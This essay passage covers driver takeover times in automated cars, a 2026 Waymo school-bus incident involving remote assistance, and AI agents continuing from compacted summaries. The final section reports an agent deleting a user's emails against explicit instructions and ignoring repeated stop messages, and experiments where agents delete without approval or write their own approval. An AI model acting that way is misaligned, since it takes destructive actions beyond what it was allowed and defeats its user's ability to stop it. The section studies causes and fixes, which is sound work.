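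Suppose Anna is answering a message on her phone when her car detects roadworks that it can't handle and sounds a chime. She looks up, drops the phone and takes hold of the wheel. She then has to work out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and do it. Her steering may take a while to settle.

These steps overlap, since Anna can reach for the wheel while she is still looking around. Researchers have mostly timed the steps that are easy to see. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, counted the measures used in 71 papers:

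| Step | What researchers timed | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | First eye movement away from the other activity | 3 |
| Look up | First look at the road scene | 6 |
| Take hold | Hands on the wheel or foot on the pedal | 14 |
| Understand | First glance at a side mirror | 3 |
| Act | Switching off the automation | 30 |
| Act | First steering or braking | 25 |
| Finish | End of the lane change | 3 |

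A glance at a mirror shows where Anna looked but not what she understood. None of these measures records the decision, which happens at some point between looking and steering.

Researchers define takeover time in different ways. Some stop timing when the driver has turned the wheel by a quarter of a degree, and others wait until ten degrees. The most common thresholds are two degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel.

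*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* studied how drivers settle after taking back control. Their steering stopped changing significantly after about eight seconds. Their skin conductance, a sign of stress or arousal, was still changing at twelve seconds, so a driver may not have calmed down even when the car is moving smoothly.

### What makes takeovers faster or slower

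*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Average takeover times for 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the averages differed between conditions, not how much drivers differed from one another. Conditions with slower averages also had a wider spread between drivers (a correlation of 0.82). Within a condition, a few drivers typically take much longer than the rest. As Zhang and colleagues point out, crash risk depends on these slow drivers, who might include someone asleep at the wheel, so a manufacturer can't use an average takeover time to determine how much warning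 is safe.

To find out what affects takeover time, they compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
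| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert* | +1.19 s |
| Takeover that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |

The rows with an asterisk rest on five or fewer studies each.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply instead of adding up. For an urgent situation with an audible request, no relevant traffic and a driver doing a hands-free visual task, the model predicts a baseline of 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this baseline by 1.26, to 2.71 seconds. Low urgency multiplies the baseline by 1.59, to 3.43 seconds. With both, the prediction is about 4.3 seconds.

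Holding a phone slows drivers' takeovers mainly because they have to move their arms back to the wheel. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, this movement took longer than perceiving and processing the warning. They recommend banning handheld activities wherever takeovers can be urgent, and suggest that a fixed screen may be safer.

A purely visual warning is a poor choice because the driver may be looking at a phone. Once the car uses sound or vibration, further refinements seem to matter little. Signals that show where the hazard is did not make drivers respond faster, although they might help them respond better.

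Age had no clear effect, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may also be more cautious and take over before they have to.

Studies disagree on how surrounding traffic affects takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take back control when there were other cars around, presumably because they had more to check. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover times were 10.8% shorter for each increase in traffic volume. Busy roads may also make a takeover feel more urgent, so both effects could be real.

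### Why longer warnings go with slower takeovers

Drivers take longer to take back control when they have more time. In one experiment, they took 2.07 seconds on average with a time budget of 3 seconds, 2.98 with 7, 3.47 with 11 and 3.08 with 15, so the effect levels off.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. If Anna has three seconds to take over, she reacts as fast as she can. If she has fifteen, she can sensibly check her mirrors and adjust her seat before she touches the controls.

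A fast takeover can therefore be a bad sign. Several of the experiments found quick but dangerous reactions, such as harsh braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a heavy mental workload. A manufacturer that judged its warnings by takeover time alone could favor warnings that come late.

Average takeover times for short time budgets are also too favourable. Drivers who never react have no takeover time, so researchers leave them out of the average, although theirs is the worst result.

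### From seconds to metres

At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. A driver who then braked hard, at 6 metres per second squared, would need another 109 metres to stop.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the driver gets seven seconds' warning, a common time budget in experiments. The lorry is 253 metres away when the warning comes. If she takes 2.72 seconds to react and then brakes hard, she stops after 207 metres, 46 metres short of the lorry.

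If she is holding a phone, putting it down adds 1.33 seconds to her takeover time, bringing it to 4.05 seconds. That is well within the seven-second budget, but she travels 146 metres before she brakes and needs 255 metres to stop, so she hits the lorry at about 18 km/h.

This example assumes the car does not slow down, though a well-designed one would brake. It also leaves out the driver's other option, steering into the next lane. That could avoid the lorry in much less space, but she would need to know whether the lane was free.

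### Hands first, understanding later

Drivers need much longer than 2.72 seconds to rebuild a picture of the surrounding traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the cars they remembered on a view from above and judged whether each was faster or slower than their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

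Drivers need to know how fast other cars are going to judge whether a gap is safe. If a car in the next lane is 50 metres behind Anna and travelling 30 km/h faster, it will draw level in six seconds. If she knows its position but not its speed, she could pull out in front of it.

In this experiment the participants only had to watch. A driver looking up from a phone also has to find the wheel, so she may need longer. But she doesn't need to remember every car on the road to brake safely in her own lane.

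Experiments in driving simulators also suggest that drivers need several seconds to regain awareness of the road. In *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, 50 people played a tablet game during a 45-minute automated drive, then were asked to take over with either four or six seconds' notice. Drivers with four seconds looked at 29% of the latent hazards (places where a danger might appear), and those with six seconds looked at 47%. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. They needed at least eight seconds to anticipate it as well as people who had been driving all along.

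Most drivers therefore have control of the car before they know what is around it. Putting their hands back on the wheel seems to be close to a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations. Someone watching Anna two seconds after the chime would see her holding the wheel and facing the road, but couldn't tell that she had no idea what was behind her.

Unlike the night shift at Piper Alpha's pump, Anna can see almost everything she needs through the windows and mirrors, but she is short of time.

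How much this lack of awareness harms a driver's decisions is less certain. Earlier research had found that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness, and Lu, Happee and de Winter tested whether a hazard changes this. They showed people clips with and without a stationary car ahead, and asked them to choose between braking, swerving and leaving the automation on. People who remembered the scene better made only somewhat better choices. A driver can correctly choose to brake after seeing only the stopped car ahead, but changing lanes also requires knowing about traffic she can see only in her mirrors.

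### How much warning to give

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long the time budget should be, and their recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, although the 2013 experiment that helped establish it also found that drivers given seven seconds had low situation awareness.

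These recommended time budgets depend heavily on which ones the researchers tested. Liang and colleagues list eleven experiments as examples, and in eight of them the researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tested, or an even longer one. Two of those eight experiments tested only one time budget. If researchers compare four seconds with seven and recommend seven, their experiment shows that four is too short but doesn't show that seven is enough.

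Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good takeover. One team tested time budgets of up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable because it wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. A third study found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget suits every driver and situation. They propose that the car should predict how long this driver will take and add a buffer:

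time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is the time left to carry out the manoeuvre after the driver's first deliberate action. In the experiments they list, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time, whereas an earlier draft by Liang and colleagues (2025) had expected it to be small. The newer figure has the same weakness as the recommendations, because it depends on which time budgets were tested.

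They also propose that results improve as the time budget grows, peak and then slowly decline, because a driver may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The improvement is well supported, but the decline is a hypothesis that they want other researchers to test.

It is hard to predict how long a driver will need to take back control. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals can show whether the driver is physically ready, and a camera can track the driver's eyes. But measures of the driver's mental state, such as heart rate, are sensitive to noise and movement. The prediction also has to allow for unusually slow drivers, who most need extra time.

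No formula helps if the car detects the problem too late. At 130 km/h, the car must recognise a problem 361 metres ahead to give a ten-second warning. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors, or cars that warn one another, over new kinds of chime.

Some takeovers are predictable, such as leaving the motorway at a known exit. Tan and Zhang, in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers’ Situation Awareness*, tested warning times for such takeovers online with 31 people. The benefit of earlier warnings levelled off at roughly 16 to 30 seconds, far longer than the warning times in most experiments on emergencies.

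### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. Simulators let researchers create dangerous situations safely, but their results could be wrong in either direction.

Participants in a simulator may not hurry, because a crash can't hurt them. But they also know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, and drivers took back control about a second faster the second time. An owner whose car has driven itself to work for months without a takeover request has had no such practice. The owner may also be tired, drunk or asleep, which few experiments allow.

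Takeover times in real cars have been shorter. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with manufacturer averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds and an overall average of 1.14 seconds. A likelier reason for the difference from 2.72 seconds is that the manufacturers were testing prototypes with drivers whose job was to watch the road, though Liang and colleagues treat the difference as a warning about simulators. The manufacturers' times are a poor guide to how quickly a customer watching a film would take over.

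Takeovers can also be far slower than average. Neville Stanton and Alexander Eriksson found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Drivers with a secondary task took much longer, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. EE World quotes the researchers' warning that designing ordinary takeovers from data on critical situations risks "unwanted consequences". A manufacturer that relied on the usual emergency experiments might rush drivers who could safely be given half a minute.

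The directions of the effects probably carry over from simulators to real roads better than their sizes do. If holding a phone slows drivers' responses in a simulator, it very likely slows them on a motorway too.

### Who is responsible during the takeover

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets the technical rules for cars that keep themselves in lane without the driver's supervision. The first version took effect on 22 January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes. The United Nations treaty database lists 57 parties to the regulation.

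The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It keeps driving in the meantime, and must brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins to slow to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand.

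This arrangement is much better than the one in many experiments, where the car drives on towards an obstacle. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time and falls within the 7 to 12 seconds in which people learn the layout of traffic, but it is still too short for them to judge other road users' speeds well.

But the driver can end the transition much sooner. Unless she forcibly overrides the system, the car hands over control once it detects that she is holding the wheel and is attentive, as measured by whether her eyes or head are directed at the road or mirrors. Anna could pass this check within three seconds. Like the travel agent's "OK" to Mr Bassok, passing it shows that the driver has received the message but not that she has understood the situation.

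According to an earlier United Nations version of the regulation, any built-in screen that the driver is using for something else must switch off when the car begins demanding that she take back control. This helps her to look up, but the car can't switch off a phone in her hand. The earlier version also leaves the rules on drivers' behaviour to each country, so the regulation doesn't settle who is to blame for a crash.

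Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person sitting at the controls while an authorised car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". She can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, such as for speeding or running a red light, but she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and wearing a seat belt. The company behind the system is responsible for how it drives.

When the car issues a transition demand, this protection continues for a set period. She legally becomes the driver again if she takes control, and she loses the protection when the period ends if she does nothing. The Act therefore passes responsibility to her whether or not she has accepted it, which avoids each side treating the other as in charge. The car must give her enough time to prepare, drive safely until the period ends, and cope safely if she never responds.

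Under the Act, a driver keeps her legal protection during the transition period. If she knows this, she has a reason to look around before taking over, as long as the car is still driving safely. The experiments suggest that many people will instead grab the wheel within a few seconds, and so become legally responsible when they know least about the traffic. Training could teach drivers to look first, but only if they can rely on the car to keep driving.

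A time budget that is too short also makes it harder to assign blame after a crash. Liang and colleagues point out that the cause may be a designer's decision about the warning rather than anything the driver did.

The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so British drivers can't yet count on this protection.

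### The few cars on sale

Honda was the first to offer a Level 3 car to the public, leasing about 100 in Japan from March 2021. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada. BMW followed in Germany in 2024. These systems worked mainly in slow motorway traffic. In Germany they were at first limited to 60 km/h, though Mercedes later raised its limit there to 95 km/h. Mercedes left the system out of the revised S-Class launched in early 2026. China approved its first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, for use on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing. General Motors has announced a Level 3 system for the American market in 2028.

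So few people have used these cars that there is little independent evidence of how ordinary owners take over. The low speeds also make takeovers easier than in most experiments. At 60 km/h, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to react travels 45 metres in that time, less than half the distance at 130 km/h. A car that stops by itself in a traffic jam is also unlikely to surprise anyone behind it. A good safety record in traffic jams would therefore be weak evidence of how safe takeovers are at motorway speed.

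## A robotaxi asks a remote worker about a school bus, Austin, 2026

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so its software can send questions to a remote worker. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a question about it to a worker in Novi, Michigan. The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the folding stop signs on the side of the bus were still out. It did not hit anyone.

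This was a very small handoff. The car kept the driving and passed on a single judgement, which came back as one word.

### 12 January, in order

The most reliable account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which the board marks as preliminary. At about 07:55, in clear weather and daylight, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. It had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two lanes each way and no divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. The board gives this sequence:

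1. The Waymo car, heading east with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. The worker in Novi replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

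Six vehicles passed the bus in all.

Some news accounts differ from the board's. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote for Reuters that the passing cars "prompted" the question. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes the Waymo car as stopping behind the bus, but it was coming the other way. The board gives no reason for the question. If the traffic did prompt the question, the software may have recognised the signals and then given weight to the drivers who ignored them. Otherwise, the software may have been unsure from the start.

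### What the worker sees and who decides

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the worker's tools. The worker can watch and rewind live video from the car's outside cameras and see a 3D picture of what the car has detected. In most exchanges, the car asks a question and the worker answers. If traffic cones stand in an odd pattern, for example, the car may ask which lane they close. The worker can also suggest a lane or a path.

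Waymo gave more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026. The system sends each question to a free worker whom Waymo has certified for that type of request, and an answer takes seconds on average. The worker then returns to a pool and may next help a different car, since workers do not watch over particular cars. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. About 70 workers, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines, are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars.

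The worker therefore joins without having seen what happened earlier. A relieving anaesthetist has the rest of the operation to notice what the briefing left out, but a remote worker may be looking at another city a few seconds later. Rewinding the video would help, but it takes time, and Waymo measures its workers on handling time as well as correctness. It also immediately withdraws the certification of a worker who makes a mistake until they have retrained.

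Waymo says that responsibility never leaves the car. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the worker as giving advice that the system "can decide to use or reject". The company is also legally responsible for a violation, because Austin's school district mails the citation to the vehicle's registered owner. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disputes Waymo's description. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", although they do not steer.

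*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on replies from seven companies. All seven refused to say how often their workers help, and all claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report raises a similar doubt about that claim, citing the Austin incident.

The doubt is justified for this kind of question. In Waymo's example of a car overruling a worker, a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path. The car can detect the cyclist, so it has its own reason to wait. When a car asks about something its software can't settle, it has much less to check the answer against, so it is least able to reject bad advice when it most needs help.

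The report's other suggestions fit the incident less well: that the worker may not have held a US driver's licence, or that a slow connection may have delivered outdated pictures. The worker was in Michigan, and Waymo's foreign licence holders work in the Philippines. Waymo puts the typical delay from its American centres at 150 milliseconds. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown them too.

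### What one word could not carry

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A worker who mistook it for a city bus would answer "No", and so would one who saw a school bus with its lights off. The car would receive the same answer in both cases, with nothing to indicate which the worker meant.

The wording also did not mention stop arms, that the car had already stopped for the bus, or that the car might drive past if the answer was "No". The worker's screen may have shown some of this, but the board has not described the screen.

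A wrong "No" can send a car past children crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait briefly. Even if workers are very accurate, "No" can be a poor reason to move. In an invented example, cars ask this question at 1,000 stops, the signals are on at 900 of them, and workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time. Workers would wrongly release 18 cars at the 900 stops and correctly release 98 at the other 100, so 16% of the 116 released cars would drive past a bus with its signals on.

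### A fuller question, a second view or a longer wait

A fuller message might read: "Stopped for a school bus. Are any red lights flashing or stop arms out? If not, the car will pass." This includes the car's current state, the signals to look for, and the consequence of the answer. The system could also use readback by showing "Signals off, arms folded, passing now" for two seconds before the car moves, so that the worker can cancel. Either change would help a worker who had misunderstood the question, but would do little for one who could not make out the signals in the video.

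A second worker would catch some of those errors. In the invented example, if two workers had to agree on "No" and their mistakes were independent, fewer than 0.4% of the released cars would pass a bus with its signals on. Real mistakes would overlap because both workers would see the same video, so the gain would be smaller. The extra work would still be small. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If 5,000 of those encounters each took ten seconds of a second worker's time, they would add about 14 hours of work a week.

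Under the third option, the car would wait by default, whatever the worker said, until its own sensors showed the lights off and the arms folded, or until the bus drove away. If the software could detect the arms on East Oltorf Street, this rule would have kept the car still. But a car might sit for a long time in front of a parked bus with a broken arm, so a more senior worker could release it after a couple of minutes.

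The companies already plan for a missing answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody replied. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose contact. These defaults did not apply on 12 January because the car received an answer.

### Or the worker simply misread the scene

Another possible explanation is that the handoff lost no information. The car asked about the right thing, and the worker had live video, a 3D view and the option to rewind. The bus was showing its signals in daylight, but the worker missed or misjudged them. If so, a better question would have got the same wrong answer, and the remedy would be better training or better cameras.

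Some error of perception does seem likely, since it is hard to look at an extended stop arm, recognise it and still answer "No". The published facts don't settle whether the question contributed. Several missing ones would:

- **The video.** A flashing light is dark part of the time, so someone who glanced at it or saw a frozen frame could miss it. The stop arms should have been easier to see, unless something blocked the view. The fourth car passed close to the Waymo car between the question and the answer.
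- **The screen.** Investigators can find out whether it showed that the car had stopped for the bus, and whether the worker could choose an answer such as "not sure".
- **The worker's account.** The worker can say whether "No" meant "not a school bus" or "signals off", and how long the decision took.
- **The car's log.** This should show whether the car moved because of the answer. The board says only that it moved afterwards, and Waymo's cars had driven past school buses before without anyone's advice.

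Waymo already trains workers on recordings of real events, so it could also test workers who don't know this case by showing them the recording. If nearly all of them answered "Yes", the Novi worker probably made an individual mistake. If many answered "No" to the original question but noticed the arms when asked a more detailed question, the problem was the wording. If they missed the arms either way, the problem was the video.

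Even if the error was one worker's slip, the design let it release a car that had stopped correctly. People who answer quick questions all day will make some mistakes, so Waymo has reason to change the procedure either way.

### The recall a month earlier

Waymo had just recalled its software over the same kind of violation. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2025 after an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus.

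NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, explains the defect. Waymo programs its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release dated 20 August, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

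The recalled defect and the Novi worker's answer have different causes, but in both cases a car reacted correctly to the bus and then moved too early. Waiting by default would address both. A designer might hesitate to do this because the feature behind the recall was originally meant to stop cars from getting in a bus's way.

Violations continued after the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists cases on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's count for the school year to 24. In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November it had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 05:20 to 09:30 and from 15:00 to 19:00 on school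 days, but Waymo refused. Agreeing would have prevented the incident on East Oltorf Street, which happened at 07:55.

### The November 2026 query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the fix was adequate. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the total number of incidents is confidential.

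A software fix for one defect would not stop a worker from giving a wrong answer. If some of the later incidents also followed bad advice, the fix may have worked as designed even though the violations continued. Only the 12 January case has a public account of what the worker said, so outsiders can't tell how often bad advice led to a violation. Waymo logs every exchange between its cars and its workers but declined to give Markey incident data.

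Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the period includes the summer holidays and somebody has to detect a violation before it can be cited. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, but Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation.

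Waymo has also said that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. By mid-January, Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations to vehicles of all kinds, far more than Waymo's 24. On East Oltorf Street, the Waymo car stopped before anyone else, and five other vehicles passed the bus illegally. But Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's violation rate may be ten times that of human drivers. District police also say that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and neither side has published those figures.

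Waymo's record on crashes is much stronger. It reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Independent analyses support its claim that its cars are safer overall, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). But a low crash rate does not show that the cars obey the school bus law, because passing a stopped bus seldom ends in a crash.

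The NTSB had not published a final report by November 2026, and its preliminary account gives no probable cause. When the board opened the investigation in January, CBS News reported that it could take 12 to 14 months. Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months.

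## AI agents that continue from a summary of their own work

An AI agent on a long job regularly hands off the work to itself. The language model that drives it can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold the user's instructions and everything the agent has read and done. When the window is nearly full, the software running the agent replaces the history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. Developers call this compaction.

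### From a full history to a page of notes

Developers measure context windows in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most coding agents compact when the window is 90% to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The process usually goes like this:

1. The agent works, and its software adds every message, file and command output to the history.
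2. When the history reaches a set length, the software interrupts the job and asks the model to summarise it.
3. The software starts a fresh context that contains the summary and leaves out the history.
4. The agent reads the summary and takes the next step.

Some agents' prompts describe the summary as a handoff. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, asks the model to "create a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", according to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). The software then presents the summary as the work of "another language model", although the same model usually wrote it.

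The receiving agent has the same abilities and habits as the sender but none of its memory, and it can't ask the sender questions. Readback wouldn't help either, because by then the original work is no longer in the context window to check it against.

Summaries are also very short. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which histories of about 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average. Summaries grew little as histories got longer. One model wrote 672 tokens about a 10,000-token history and 857 about one ten times as long.

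The full record may still exist after compaction. In Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compaction changes only what the model sees, and the software keeps the full history.

### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had been deleting her email against her instructions. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to".

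The agent began deleting emails in bulk. One of its commands included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Yue wrote "Do not do that" from her phone at 18:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 18:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 18:03. The agent kept going, so she ran to the computer and shut the agent down. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

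Yue said the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to her. She had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, but said she might have missed one.

Compaction is a plausible cause of the first deletions. It doesn't explain why the agent ignored three messages telling it to stop, because by her account they came after the instruction was lost.

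### The same instruction in a controlled test

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce this behaviour. They built an inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and summarised its history with the prompt that OpenClaw uses. The user asked it to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but told it, "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool required no approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard against unapproved deletions.

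The researchers ran the task 20 times until compaction, which occurred at 100,000 tokens. They then continued from each summary five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going." None of the phrases authorised a deletion.

No agent deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). These rates are rough because the 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, about five of which kept the instruction.

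One summary changed the agent's task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. In 47 sessions the instruction was gone but the agent deleted nothing, so the user would have had no sign of the loss.

Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote something like an approval for itself and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. Even with the instruction restated, the agent still works from a summary that may describe the wrong job.

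The summary prompt already included a heading for the missing information, "Constraints & Preferences", much like the line for contingency plans in I-PASS, but it also let the model write "(none)" there.

### What the 17% average mixes together

An instruction like Yue's is a side constraint, a standing rule about how to do a task. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 of them, such as giving measurements in metric units or never opening files in a confidential folder. They placed each one at the start of long histories and used another model to judge whether it was still there after compaction. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with all of them.

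On average, 17% of the constraints survived. The average covers eight compaction methods and three kinds of history, with very different results:

| Compaction method | Agent using tools | Research task | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete less important words (LLMLingua-2) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B summary | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B summary | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
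| gpt-oss-120b summary, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b summary, prompt with a constraints heading | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini summary, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini summary, prompt with a constraints heading | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The first two methods don't write summaries and had almost no chance of keeping a rule from the start of the history. The four rows for downloadable models average 9%, and the two for GPT-5.4-mini average 50%. GPT-5.4-mini was also tested on fewer, longer histories of 220,000 tokens. The 17% is therefore a poor guide to how any particular agent will behave.

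The chat column is the least realistic because each 100,000-token chat joined about 128 separate conversations on related topics, and few people keep one session going that long. However, the constraints began "For the rest of this session", so they still applied at the end.

The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of them.

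A user can make a constraint a little more likely to survive summarization by placing it late, marking it as important or repeating it. On the tool-using histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints placed at the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. Marking a request "This is an important constraint" raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. Repeating a constraint helped up to about ten times, and repetitions beyond about 30 made no further difference.

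Keeping the whole history doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a rule 100,000 tokens back has less effect even when it is still in the context window. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a choice between an answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it. On the tool-using histories, the model chose the answer that followed it 46% of the time without the constraint, 65% with the constraint at the start of the full history, and over 95% with the constraint right after a summary.

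### Keeping the rules out of the summary

That last result suggests storing the rules separately and adding them after the summary. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message as it arrived and copy any standing instruction to a list, which the software appended after every compaction. The list retained 90% to 95% of the constraints in the three kinds of history, and agents then chose the answer that followed the constraint 93% to 96% of the time. Asking the summariser more firmly to preserve constraints was much less effective. On chats, it raised retention from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

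The extractor's task was easier because the constraints were explicitly worded to last for the session. Everyday instructions are often vaguer about how long they apply. Entries also have to come off the list when they are no longer valid. If Yue had read the suggestions and replied "go ahead", a note to wait would have been wrong from then on.

Chen (2026) tested seven models in *Governance Decay*. Each agent received a rule, did routine work until its context was compacted into a summary, and then got a request that would break the rule. When the rule was still in context, no agent broke it. After compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models. Copying the rule back in after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, brought the rate back to zero.

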